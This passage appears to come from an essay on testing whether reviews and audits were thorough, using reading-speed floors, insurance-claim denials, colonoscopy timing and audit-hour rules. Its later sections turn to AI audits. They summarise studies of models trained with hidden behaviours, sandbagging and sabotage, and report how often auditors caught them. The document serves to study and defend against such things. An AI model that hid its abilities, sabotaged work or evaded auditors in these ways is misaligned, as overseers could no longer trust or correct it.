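*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combines 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimates that people read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, 100,000 words take about seven hours. An auditor who finished in one hour would have had to read nearly 1,700 words a minute.

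The average is too strict as a floor, since many people read faster. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Even at 600, twice the top of that range, the transcripts would take two hours and 47 minutes. The one-hour sign-off therefore falls well below the floor, while a three-hour one would be suspicious but perhaps not impossible. It makes sense to set the floor generously, because saying that a review fell below it amounts to accusing the reviewer of making a false statement.

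In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a few adequate reviews were short, so a short review still had some chance of being adequate. There are no such exceptions when a review took less than the true minimum time needed to read the material, and a reader should give almost no credence to the claim that the reviewer read everything. Taking longer than the minimum is much less informative, because the minimum is based on speeds for following ordinary prose, and an auditor who has to judge whether a chemistry answer is dangerous will need longer.

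### Answers too quick to count

Researchers in educational testing have gone furthest in developing the argument that work done in less than some minimum time can't be real. Students who take a test that doesn't affect their grades sometimes click through it without reading the questions, so their scores understate what they know. Testers can ask students afterwards how hard they tried, but they may not answer truthfully, and one answer at the end doesn't show when they stopped trying.

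Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, used the computer's record of how long each student spent on each question. They set a minimum time for every question and treated any quicker answer as a guess. A student's response-time effort is then:

response-time effort = answers that took at least the minimum time ÷ number of questions

A student who answers 50 questions, ten of them too quickly, scores 40/50, or 0.8.

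Testers can set the minimum time by how much there is to read, for example three seconds for a one-line question and ten for a long paragraph. They can also plot how long each student took on a question. The plot often has a narrow peak in the first few seconds, from students who guessed, and a broader one later, from students who worked out an answer. Testers then set the minimum in the gap between the peaks. Kong, Wise and Bhola compared four methods of setting the minimum in 2007, including using a single minimum for the whole test, and found that they gave very similar results.

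Researchers validate the minimum times by checking whether the quick answers look like guesses. On a question with four options, quick answers should be right about a quarter of the time. If they are right much more often, some students are probably just fast, and the minimum is too high. The effort scores should also agree to some extent with students' own reports of their effort, but shouldn't simply follow their academic ability.

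Timing each item separately can reveal skipping that the total time would hide. Suppose the auditor takes the expected seven hours over her 100 transcripts, but spends 18 minutes on each of the first 20 and 45 seconds on each of the other 80. With a minimum of two minutes per transcript, or 500 words a minute, only the first 20 would pass, so her score would be 0.2.

The method is harder to apply where people can move back and forth freely. Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, explain that response-time effort is meant for questions where students must select an answer before moving on, and they outline a more general process for other tests. An auditor who switches between transcripts, notes and a search tool is doing a very different kind of task, and there is usually no answer key to check the minimum times against.

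### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

A well-known dispute over review speed concerns Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each request would have taken about 25,000 hours.

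Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it isn't, a company doctor signs the rejection. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said 50 rejections took about ten seconds.

The average alone doesn't prove that nobody looked at the records. At 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 takes a minute, long enough to glance at one file and sign off on the other 49 denials unread. The former employees' accounts are evidence against even that much checking. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped develop the system, also told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

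Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the check takes place after treatment, so nobody is refused care. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the system automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match.

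Most of this reply doesn't address how long the doctors spent. Cigna's best argument is that comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor. If the list is sound, software can apply it correctly in a fraction of a second, so speed is poor evidence that any particular rejection was wrong.

Still, a sound general rule can fail for a particular patient. One rejected claim was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed the patient was deficient. Cigna turned down his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but an independent reviewer later found that the test had been necessary. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so a small number of appeals wouldn't show that the other rejections were correct.

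Several patients sued. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, calling ProPublica's article misleading and describing PxDx as a check on whether a patient's plan covered the treatment. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. The plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the judge ruled that letting an algorithm decide while a director pushes the button conflicts with the plans' plain language. He also reasoned that, as alleged, doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request can't even oversee the algorithm.

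The court hasn't found that the 1.2-second figure is accurate. At that stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' factual claims were true. Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027.

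Three of the six patients couldn't pursue their complaints about PxDx itself because Cigna presented evidence that the system had never handled their claims, and they had no evidence that it had. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits. An average over 300,000 rejections can show that the doctors can't have read most of the files, but checking any one file requires the record for that file.

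### Journals that accept papers too quickly

Unusual speed has also helped expose poor peer review. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac and colleagues examined *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal. The time from submission to acceptance had suddenly become much shorter in its 2021 volumes, and several blocks of articles shared submission and acceptance dates.

The researchers also found that many articles replaced ordinary technical terms with strange ones, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence." This suggested that someone had used software to disguise copied text. A competent referee would probably have noticed the odd phrases. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) reports that the journal had published at least 400 problematic articles. Elsevier acknowledged the errors and asked experts to reassess all the suspect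 articles.

The dates were suspicious because they differed so much from the journal's own history, and because referees working independently are unlikely to finish a whole block of papers on the same day. The floor argument doesn't quite apply here, since a referee needs only about four hours to review a paper and even an acceptance within a week leaves enough time. Forty separate test reports from an AI evaluator could raise the same suspicion if they all had the same sign-off date.

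Without such a pattern, a quick acceptance is weak evidence that the review wasn't real. Predatory publishers, which charge authors but provide little or no peer review, advertise their speed. But a journal may also be fast because it signed up its referees in advance, as *Biology Open* did.

The publisher MDPI is harder to classify. *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) cites an analysis that attributes its growth, from 36,000 papers in 2017 to 167,000 in 2020, to special issues and very fast turnaround. The paper criticises MDPI's editorial work, but it also reports that MDPI rejected its authors' own submissions three times, so the publisher evidently doesn't accept everything.

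### Honest reasons for a fast review

The auditor who signed off 100,000 words after an hour might have read only a sample. In an hour she could read about 14 of the 100 transcripts in full. If she picked them at random and found nothing wrong, almost one in five of all such transcripts could still have problems, by the same 95 per cent standard as the rule of three. Her review would be honest but not very reassuring. To check this explanation, a reader needs the list of transcripts she opened and the method she used to choose them, preferably written down before she started.

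She might instead have glanced at every transcript to decide which ones to read in full. Reading the first 100 words of each would take 42 minutes and leave time to read four in full. This triage works well when the model refuses a request at once and the conversation ends there, but fails when the model refuses at first and complies later. A second reviewer can test it by reading in full a random sample of the transcripts she set aside.

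Familiar material is quicker to read, and the time saved can be roughly estimated. If every transcript opens with the same 700 words of instructions, the auditor has to read those only once, which leaves about 30,700 words. Anyone with the files can confirm the repetition using ordinary file-comparison software. But the remaining text would still take her just over two hours to read, so the repetition wouldn't fully explain a one-hour review.

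A reviewer may have done most of the reading before the recorded time began. A sign-off time often covers only the last step, as when a lawyer spends a week on a contract and signs it in ten seconds. Access logs, dated notes and earlier drafts can support this explanation. The transcripts' dates can disprove it if they are later than the claimed reading.

Finally, software may have done the reading, as at Cigna and in the Hugging Face investigation. In that case, the auditor should keep her instructions to the software and its full output, so that someone else can rerun it and check some of what it passed over. The floor test still applies to whatever she claims to have read herself, so an hour is enough if she read only a ten-page summary.

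All of these explanations may be true, but the first, second and last conflict with a signed statement that she read 100 transcripts. She would need to correct the statement even if the review was good enough for its purpose.

### Applying the test to an AI audit

The floor test requires a known amount of material and a claim that somebody read it. Most descriptions of AI audits include neither. The test can't show that "two weeks of red teaming" was too short, because nobody knows how much there was to read, and inventing a new attack has no minimum time.

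Some parts of an audit have a minimum duration. Twenty one-hour interviews take a single interviewer at least 20 hours. The minimum can be more precise for automated tests, because a limit on tokens per minute is exact, unlike reading speed. If a report lists two days for a test that would take six at the stated limit, either the report contains an error or the testers had faster access than it describes.

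The test also helps readers find out what "reviewed" means. METR disclosed that software had read most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, but anyone who knew how long the transcripts were could have worked that out even if the report hadn't mentioned it.

The investigation also shows how much the floor test can miss. At an assumed 500 words a page, one person would take about 35 hours to read a thousand pages of the software's analysis. Three people working ten-hour days for six days had 180 hours between them, so by the floor test they could have read it all. Outsiders know they didn't only because the investigators admitted it.

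An audit firm could get closer to response-time effort by recording how long each reviewer had each transcript open and publishing the share that stayed open long enough to read. It would need to check its minimum reading times, perhaps by planting known faults in some transcripts and seeing whether reviewers who close them quickly miss more. Even then, a high share would be weak evidence of careful reading, since a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave a transcript open without reading it.

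## What happens when time spent becomes a target?

Requiring reviewers to spend longer usually raises the time they record, but it doesn't reliably make them find more. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals told doctors to search more slowly and researchers counted what the doctors found.

People call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it more simply in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Long hours may be a sign of careful work as long as the reviewers who work them are mostly careful. Once a regulator demands long hours from everyone, careless reviewers will report them too.

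### Four ways to meet a time target

Suppose a regulator requires 40 hours for an AI audit that a team used to finish in 25. The team could respond in at least four ways:

| Response | What the team does | Hours worked | Hours recorded | Extra faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Holds longer meetings | 40 | 40 | None |
| False recording | Works as before and writes down 40 | 25 | 40 | None |
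| Slower work on easy parts | Rereads conversations in which the model plainly refused | 40 | 40 | Few |
| Real improvement | Reads transcripts it used to skip | 40 | 40 | Possibly many |

The regulator sees 40 hours in every case. Computer logs might expose falsely recorded hours, but they look much the same whether a reviewer spends the extra time on easy transcripts or hard ones. A reviewer who has to average eight minutes per transcript may, without any bad intention, spend the extra minutes on the easy ones because they are more comfortable to read.

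A target can also improve the work while making time a worse signal. If every team responds by doing more thorough audits, all the reports will show 40 hours, and readers won't be able to tell from the hours which teams are careful. In the earlier example, where hasty reviewers padded their time, the signal disappeared without any improvement in the audits.

### Slower doctors find more

During a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and then searches for growths while pulling it back out. The growths that matter most are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Doctors call the time spent on this search the withdrawal time. It is much like a review rate, because every doctor has to cover roughly the same length of bowel.

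*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay et al., 2006) compared 12 experienced gastroenterologists at one large practice. Their withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes in exams where they removed nothing. Experts already considered six minutes the minimum for a proper look. Doctors who averaged at least six minutes found growths in 28.3 per cent of screening patients, compared with 11.8 per cent for the faster doctors.

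That gap is large, but the study included only 12 doctors, and a careful doctor may both take longer and look more skilfully. Barclay and colleagues called the study preliminary.

Much larger samples show the same pattern. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* covers 31,780 colonoscopies and finds that each extra minute is associated with about 14 per cent higher odds of finding an adenoma. Even a sample this large doesn't show that the extra time causes the higher detection. Removing a growth, or polyp, takes time, so finding one can make an exam longer, just as recording defects lengthened the inspection meetings at Lucent. *Man Vs Machine* (Bhandari, Hlaing and colleagues, 2021) measured withdrawal time using time-stamped images from a hospital database and found an average of 12.9 minutes across all exams, but 8.8 minutes in exams without polyps.

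### Telling doctors to slow down

Requiring endoscopists, the people who perform colonoscopies, to slow down may not help them find more polyps. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney et al., 2008) studied an institution that asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the colonoscope. Among exams in which they treated nothing, the share that met the target rose from 65 per cent to almost 100. The endoscopists were finding 0.48 polyps per exam at the start, and over 23,910 colonoscopies that rate did not noticeably increase for either large or small polyps.

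The result is weaker evidence against extra time than it appears, because about two-thirds of exams already met the target and the policy could lengthen only the remaining third. If doctors had found 22 per cent more polyps in those exams, roughly the gain from three extra minutes in a later randomised trial, the overall figure would have risen from 0.48 to about 0.52. The study could have missed a change that small.

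Something similar happened at a hospital in Sheffield, England, which in 2018 began uploading its results to a national database and told its endoscopists that it was monitoring their individual figures. *Impact of the National Endoscopy Database (NED) on colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Shiha, Al-Rifaie and Thoufeeq, 2021) compared the same 25 endoscopists before and after the change. Their average withdrawal time rose from 7.7 minutes in 2016 to 9.3 in 2019, by which time all of them averaged more than the national minimum of six. On average they found polyps in 29.9 per cent of exams in 2016 and 28.3 per cent in 2019.

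Three surgeons had averaged four minutes or less in 2016, so they should have had the most to gain:

| | Minutes, 2016 | Minutes, 2019 | Exams with polyps, 2016 | Exams with polyps, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 3 | 7 | 25.8% | 19.1% |
| Surgeon B | 3.5 | 7 | 22.4% | 10.2% |
| Surgeon C | 4 | 6.3 | 17.2% | 17.7% |

Each of them did between 67 and 142 exams a year, so the two declines may be due to chance or to different patients. Still, there is no sign of the jump we would expect from Barclay and colleagues' comparison.

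Some of the increase in Sheffield's times may not be real. The researchers excluded some exams that can take longer, such as those with several polyps to remove, from the 2016 times, but the database didn't allow them to do the same for 2019. The endoscopists were already finding polyps at a rate well above the national benchmark, which may have left less room for improvement.

In both years, the endoscopists who took longer tended to find more polyps (the correlation was 0.38 in 2016 and 0.50 in 2019). But the same doctors had slowed down between those years and found no more polyps. Someone who saw only the 2019 figures might have concluded that slowing doctors down works.

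*Endoscopy Unit Level Interventions to Improve Adenoma Detection Rate* (Arora, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) pooled five before-and-after studies in which doctors knew that a nurse was timing them. The odds of finding an adenoma were 35 per cent higher afterwards, but the plausible range, from 7 per cent lower to 96 per cent higher, is too wide to show whether timing has an effect. In the two studies that confirmed doctors had slowed down, the odds were 65 per cent higher. At one hospital, seven gastroenterologists went from finding adenomas in 21 per cent of patients to finding them in 36 per cent. They may have searched harder because someone was watching, regardless of how long they took.

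### Doctors' own records run long

A time target is easier to meet when people report their own times. Bhandari and colleagues found that endoscopists reported an average of 10.8 minutes for exams without polyps, two minutes more than the images showed. *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* covers 126 patients at a German hospital. Physicians in the study overestimated the time in 88 per cent of the exams that took less than six minutes according to video.

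Neither study shows that anyone lied. The German physicians estimated the time in their usual way, with a clock on the wall, and the researchers compared their figures with a time that excluded removing growths and taking samples. Few people could subtract those minutes accurately from memory. An honest error of two minutes is enough to make a six-minute exam appear to meet an eight-minute target. A hospital that relies on doctors' own figures could therefore record better compliance even if no one searched for longer.

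### When extra minutes do help

Randomised trials show the effect of time more clearly, because chance decides which patients get the longer search. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2022) assigned 1,027 patients to a withdrawal of six or nine minutes, with a timer to control the doctor's pace. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1 per cent of the six-minute group and 36.6 per cent of the nine-minute group. The difference was larger for less experienced doctors, whose rate rose from 23.5 to 36.8 per cent. *9-Minute Withdrawal Time Improves Adenoma Detection Rate Compared With 6-Minute Withdrawal Time* (Aziz, Haghbin and colleagues, 2023) combined three trials with 2,159 patients and found that the longer search increased the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 23 per cent.

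In a later Chinese trial, reported by The Hospitalist, doctors examined each section of the bowel twice to find what the first look had missed. They missed 14.5 per cent of adenomas when the first look took nine minutes and 36.6 per cent when it took six. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the longer look, because patients who had the short look first had the long one second, and a longer second look is more likely to uncover misses. A fairer comparison is the share of patients with a detected adenoma, which was 42.3 per cent for nine minutes and 33.5 per cent for six.

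These trials are consistent with the policies' disappointing results. Every patient in the nine-minute group was meant to get three more minutes than patients in the six-minute group, whereas the seven-minute policy could change only about a third of exams. The timer also controlled how fast the doctor moved during the search, but a rule about total time lets a doctor rush past awkward folds and spend longer where the view is good. Arora and colleagues point out that slow withdrawal may achieve little unless the doctor also washes the bowel, looks behind its folds and goes back over difficult sections.

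*Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports that doctors in Barclay's practice adopted careful inspection techniques and a minimum withdrawal time of eight minutes, and the share of patients with a detected growth rose from 23.5 to 34.7 per cent. Some doctors still averaged less than eight minutes, and they found growths in 23.3 per cent of patients, almost the same as the practice's old average. The study can't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the techniques, since doctors who ignored one instruction may have ignored the other.

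Researchers have also tried to count only the time spent inspecting. Ordinary withdrawal time includes washing, suctioning and taking samples, as *Inspection time during colonoscopy withdrawal* explains. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted real-time monitoring of effective withdrawal time during colonoscopy*, Lui, Ko and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to estimate the amount of good-quality inspection, or "effective withdrawal time", in 350 recordings. If we pick at random one exam that found an adenoma and one that didn't, the exam that found one has the longer effective time in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary withdrawal time.

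American gastroenterology societies have since raised their target for average withdrawal time from six minutes to eight, partly because of the trials. But Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, notes that withdrawal time isn't one of their priority measures, which include finding adenomas in more than 35 per cent of eligible patients over 45. Ziad Gellad, a gastroenterologist at Duke University, considers timing useful when a doctor's detection rate is too low, but he told The Hospitalist that it "should not be a goal in and of itself".

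### Auditors who record too few hours

Financial auditors often face the opposite pressure. Their firm may charge a fixed fee, and its managers budget staff hours for each task. Staff who exceed the budget look slow and reduce the firm's profit. An auditor might therefore finish a task at home and leave those hours off the timesheet, which researchers call under-reporting. Another might mark a step as complete without doing it, which researchers call premature sign-off.

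Under-reporting hours makes a thorough audit look quicker than it was, while premature sign-off makes the audit worse and keeps the recorded hours on budget. A reader who sees 100 hours recorded against a budget of 100 can't tell whether the staff worked 120 hours or skipped a fifth of the steps.

Surveys of auditors differ on whether misconduct keeps increasing as time budgets get tighter. Kelley and Margheim (1990) found that it increased at first but became less common when budgets were practically impossible to meet, perhaps because nobody then blamed staff for missing them. Otley and Pierce (1996) surveyed senior staff at large audit firms in Ireland and found that it kept increasing. Both studies relied on auditors to admit to misconduct, so they may understate how often it happened.

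Under-reporting can also sustain itself. If a job takes 120 hours but staff record 100, a manager who bases the next budget on last year's timesheets will set it at 100 again.

More recent evidence from South Korea suggests that low fees may add to the pressure. *Do low audit fees lead to a decrease of audit hours?* covers 5,517 annual audits from 2011 to 2014 and finds that when fees were unusually low, auditors' hours fell short of a standard amount. The shortfall was smaller at the four largest firms. These were recorded hours, so some auditors may have done the usual work and reported less of it.

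### Rules that set minimum hours

Greece and South Korea have set minimum hours for financial audits. *Determinants of audit time as a proxy of audit quality* found that some Greek audits fell short of the minimum just before it took effect. Hours were higher relative to the minimum at large companies, at companies with more debt and where a multinational firm did the audit. The rule was therefore likely to matter most for small companies and local audit firms, and many other auditors could comply without changing anything. The data stop before the rule took effect, so they can't show whether it improved audits.

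South Korea's rule followed a major accounting scandal at the shipbuilder Daewoo. A law that took effect in 2018 provided for standard audit hours, and the first ones applied in 2019. *Assessing the Appropriateness of the Standard Audit Hour Model* describes them as the minimum that auditors need to comply with auditing standards. The accountants' institute calculates the hours with a formula based on the company's size, listing status and other features, then adjusts them for factors such as the audit team's experience. The study also reports concerns that the model is too complex and the adjustments hard to justify. The law requires a review every three years, and according to Asia Business Daily's *Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants Announces Finalization*, the institute has already revised the hours once more to reflect new regulations and changes in auditing.

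Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports that audit hours, fees and quality all rose after the rule on standard hours came in. Quality also seems to have improved more where hours rose more, as we would expect if the extra hours helped. But the rule was one of several reforms that followed the scandal, and the newspaper reports doubts about whether it caused the improvement.

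Some of the increase in hours may also have come from better record-keeping. An auditor who used to leave evening work off the timesheet has a reason to include it once the firm must meet a minimum. Recorded hours could then rise even if auditors worked no more than before.

Jeong Do-jin, a business professor at Chung-Ang University, told the newspaper that auditors should compete on quality and that uniform hours are inappropriate. Suppose a firm can do a good audit in 800 hours and the minimum is 1,000. The firm gains nothing from its efficiency unless it has a worthwhile use for the other 200 hours, and padding is the easiest way to fill them.

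When audit hours are published, companies may want a high number as much as auditors do. *Increasing Audit Effort through the Public Disclosure of Audit Hours* finds that South Korean companies with better environmental, social and governance ratings obtained more audit hours between 2011 and 2019. It suggests that shareholders wanted the hours as assurance that the ratings were sound. Since 2014, audit reports there have also had to disclose the hours spent on a separate quality review of the audit, according to *Investor response to engagement quality review hours* (2024), so companies and auditors may have a reason to increase that number too.

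### Viewing time as a check at Meta

Time spent may work better as a check on another target. In 2022, Meta described on its engineering blog how it was trying to reduce the time programmers waited for colleagues to review their code. Rewarding speed alone could have encouraged reviewers to approve changes without reading them, so Meta also tracked "eyeball time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change on screen.

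If the wait gets shorter while eyeball time stays the same, the code probably spent less time with nobody looking at it. If eyeball time falls too, reviewers may have started approving changes unread. Reviewers had little reason to inflate their eyeball time, because Meta was trying to shorten the wait and wasn't asking anyone to look for longer. Software also recorded the time, so the result didn't depend on memory.

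Steady viewing time doesn't prove that people read carefully, and a drop might only mean that a new tool had made the code easier to follow. But an AI developer could use the same check when it shortens its testing. OpenAI cited gains from automation when it defended its shorter testing windows in 2025. If it had also published the hours experts spent on each model before and after the change, outsiders could have judged whether automation had replaced expert attention or only waiting and routine work.

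### How AI testing figures could grow

There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer inflating its testing hours. The risk is inferred from other fields and from who controls the figures. A developer usually decides which hours to count and publishes the total in the documents released with a model, where a large number makes the model look safer. Contractors who charge by the hour also gain from a large figure. Participants in a reward scheme, who earn money only for successful attacks, have much less reason to exaggerate their hours.

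In the best-documented case, however, Anthropic published the low end of its estimate of the hours spent on the first test of its Constitutional Classifiers. A less cautious company could have used the same logs to report "up to 7,400 hours."

A developer could report a large number of testing hours without lying. Suppose it hires ten testers full time for two weeks and pays them for 800 hours. They spend half of that on training, meetings and writing up, which leaves 400 hours of testing. The logs show them actively exchanging messages with the model for 250 hours. If they find nothing serious, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one find in about 267 hours using the paid time, but one in about 83 using the active time. Counting paid time therefore makes the same result look more than three times as reassuring. Counting only active time may be too strict, since testers are also working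 when they plan an attack.

Machine time is even easier to inflate. If 500 copies of an AI agent attack a model at once for 20 hours, the developer can report "10,000 hours of red teaming". A reader who assumes human experts did the work would be badly misled, even if the automated test was good.

Attempts are also easy to multiply. A program could send each of 2,000 prompts 50 times and produce 100,000 attempts. Some repetition is useful, because a model may refuse a request 49 times and comply on the fiftieth. But the test still covers only 2,000 prompts. A developer who had to reach a target number of attempts would find it much cheaper to repeat old prompts than to pay someone to write new ones.

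A long review makes an outside evaluator's report look more authoritative, but evaluators who want better access have a reason to publicise how little time they got. The three investigators at OpenAI were open about their six days on site and the analysis they never read. An evaluator hoping to impress the next client might have mentioned only the four weeks between the agreement and publication.

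### The case for minimum times

Minimum times can still be worthwhile because they protect testers from being rushed. In the randomised trials, doctors with six minutes missed adenomas that they would probably have found with nine, despite good technique and good intentions. The larger gains among less experienced doctors suggest that a minimum might matter most for new evaluators, who have more to learn about a model before they can search it well.

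The effect of a time requirement depends largely on who has to comply. South Korea's standard hours apply to the auditor's own work, so an efficient auditor may have to pad their hours. A minimum testing window, such as the EU code's 20 business days, applies mainly to the company that provides access. An evaluator who finishes after 12 days can stop without having to account for the other eight. The minimum also helps evaluators who are afraid to ask for more time because they depend on the company's goodwill.

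Meeting a minimum testing time shows only that a company gave testers a chance to do the work. The minimum will probably do more good if regulators don't treat compliance as evidence that testers did the work, because evaluators would then have little to gain from stretching a finished test.

The minimum could still become the standard offer. A company that would once have negotiated 30 days for a difficult evaluation might point to the rule and refuse to go beyond 20. Evaluators would need a way to request an extension if the work needed more time, and to publish that they had asked.

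## What would show adequacy better than hours?

The most direct way to measure reviewers' thoroughness is to plant known faults and count how many they find. Researchers can also estimate what a review missed from the overlap between two teams' findings, or from how often recent tests still turned up something new. These methods take more work than recording hours, and people can game them too, but they measure what a search found rather than how long it lasted.

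### Planted faults

Researchers tested the BMJ's reviewers by putting errors into manuscripts, and a company could test its auditors in much the same way. Suppose it plants ten faults without telling the auditors what they are. The auditors find six of them, along with 12 real faults. If they caught 60 per cent of the planted faults, they probably caught about 60 per cent of the real ones, so:

estimated real faults = 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

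That leaves about eight real faults that nobody has found.

With only ten planted faults, the estimate is rough. Auditors who find six out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate of 26 to 88 per cent, which would mean between 14 and 46 real faults. If they found 24 out of 40 instead, the range would narrow to 16–28 real faults.

The estimate also depends on planted and real faults being equally hard to find. If auditors are twice as likely to find a planted fault as a real one, those who catch 60 per cent of the planted faults catch only 30 per cent of the real ones. There would then be 40 real faults, with 28 unfound, and the auditors could not tell from their results that the estimate was wrong.

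This is a serious problem for AI audits, because the way someone plants a fault can matter more than what the fault is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator could write 25,000 tokens and then had ten guesses at the behaviour. With its best tool, it succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts. Its success rate was about 85 per cent on models trained on documents about the behaviour, which implies about 31 per cent on models that learned the same behaviours from example conversations. A company could therefore make its auditors look more than twice as successful by planting faults with documents instead of conversations.

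The people who plant faults can also tell, to some extent, which ones will be hard to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher plant faults in AI safety projects and predict how easily auditors would find them. The predictions correlated at 0.53 with how well human auditors did. No human or AI auditor found any of the faults in the three projects the researcher rated hardest, although two of those projects were nearly identical. A developer seeking a flattering result could use the same judgement to pick easy faults, so someone else should choose them.

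Auditors can cheat too, by reporting everything that looks odd, because anyone who flags every model as faulty will catch all the planted faults. The remedy is to mix in clean models and count the false alarms, which can be very common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports on an AI auditor that examined an ordinary model with no planted quirk. The auditor correctly found no quirk in only 8 to 53 per cent of attempts, depending on the instructions the model had received. With the instructions that produced the lowest figure, the auditor typically made up a goal, such as keeping users engaged.

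Planting a fault in a model means training a separate copy and making sure that nobody releases it. Doctoring transcripts takes much less work. Mixing 20 doctored transcripts into the 1,500 that the imaginary firm Alder reads would add four hours to its 300 hours of reading.

### What auditing games have found

An auditing game is a planted-fault test in which one team plants the faults and another has limited time to find them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) credits the idea to a paper by Marks and colleagues from earlier that year. In that paper, human teams searched for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model.

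Later games have varied widely in difficulty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of three or four people to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked one auditor to pick out the models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work.

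| Game | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 2 hours | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 90 minutes per audit | 17 per cent of planted faults fully identified |

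Treutlein and colleagues' auditor got every model right in two hours, while Taylor and colleagues' team spent 240 person-hours and got most of its models wrong. The main reason is surely that the sabotaging models in the two-hour audit did nothing to hide, though the auditor may well have been skilled too. The sandbagging models in the longer audit came from a red team that was trying to fool the investigators, partly by giving harmless models suspicious habits. In the first phase, the investigators flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, a worse result than random guessing would give on average.

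Their improvement in the second phase probably came more from a new method than from the extra 80 hours. The rules now let them train the models, and training on a single correct answer was enough to reveal a sandbagger's full ability. This training sometimes raised harmless models' scores too, so false alarms remained a problem. With one team and so few models, the game can't provide a reliable detection rate.

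Treutlein and colleagues also found that Anthropic's automated auditor needed human help. It produced thousands of transcripts, but its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human auditor found the evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

Shenoy and colleagues' game is the most useful for judging the effect of time, because auditors had to report after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. The game had 33 faults planted across 12 research projects, plus ten honest projects to catch false alarms. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, with help from AI and permission to run experiments. After 30 minutes, they had fully identified 14 per cent of the faults they could have found. The figure was 17 per cent after both 60 and 90 minutes. Sixteen of the 33 faults went entirely unidentified, even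 in part.

Adding people seems to have helped more than adding minutes. With partial finds counted as half, two 30-minute reports by different auditors together covered 32 per cent of the most serious faults, while one 60-minute report covered 18 per cent. Three 30-minute reports covered 39 per cent, and one 90-minute report covered 25 per cent. The comparison favours the groups, because each auditor had five guesses and somebody would have to pick the right ones out of ten or fifteen. The auditors also knew they had 90 minutes, so they may have paced themselves.

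AI agents also benefit from pooling. Anthropic's agent solved the hidden-goal game in 13 per cent of single attempts, and 42 per cent of the time when the researchers combined the findings of many copies. Agents can also replay a game as often as necessary, whereas people can play it only once because they then know the answer. But an agent's success rate applies only to that agent, so a firm that relies on human experts would have to test them separately.

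### Two independent teams

If two teams examine the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed, without any planted faults. Suppose one team finds 15 problems and the other finds 12, with six in common. The first team found half of the second team's 12 problems. If it also found half of all the problems, there must be 30:

estimated problems = 15 × 12 ÷ 6 = 30

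The teams found 21 different problems between them, so about nine remain that neither saw.

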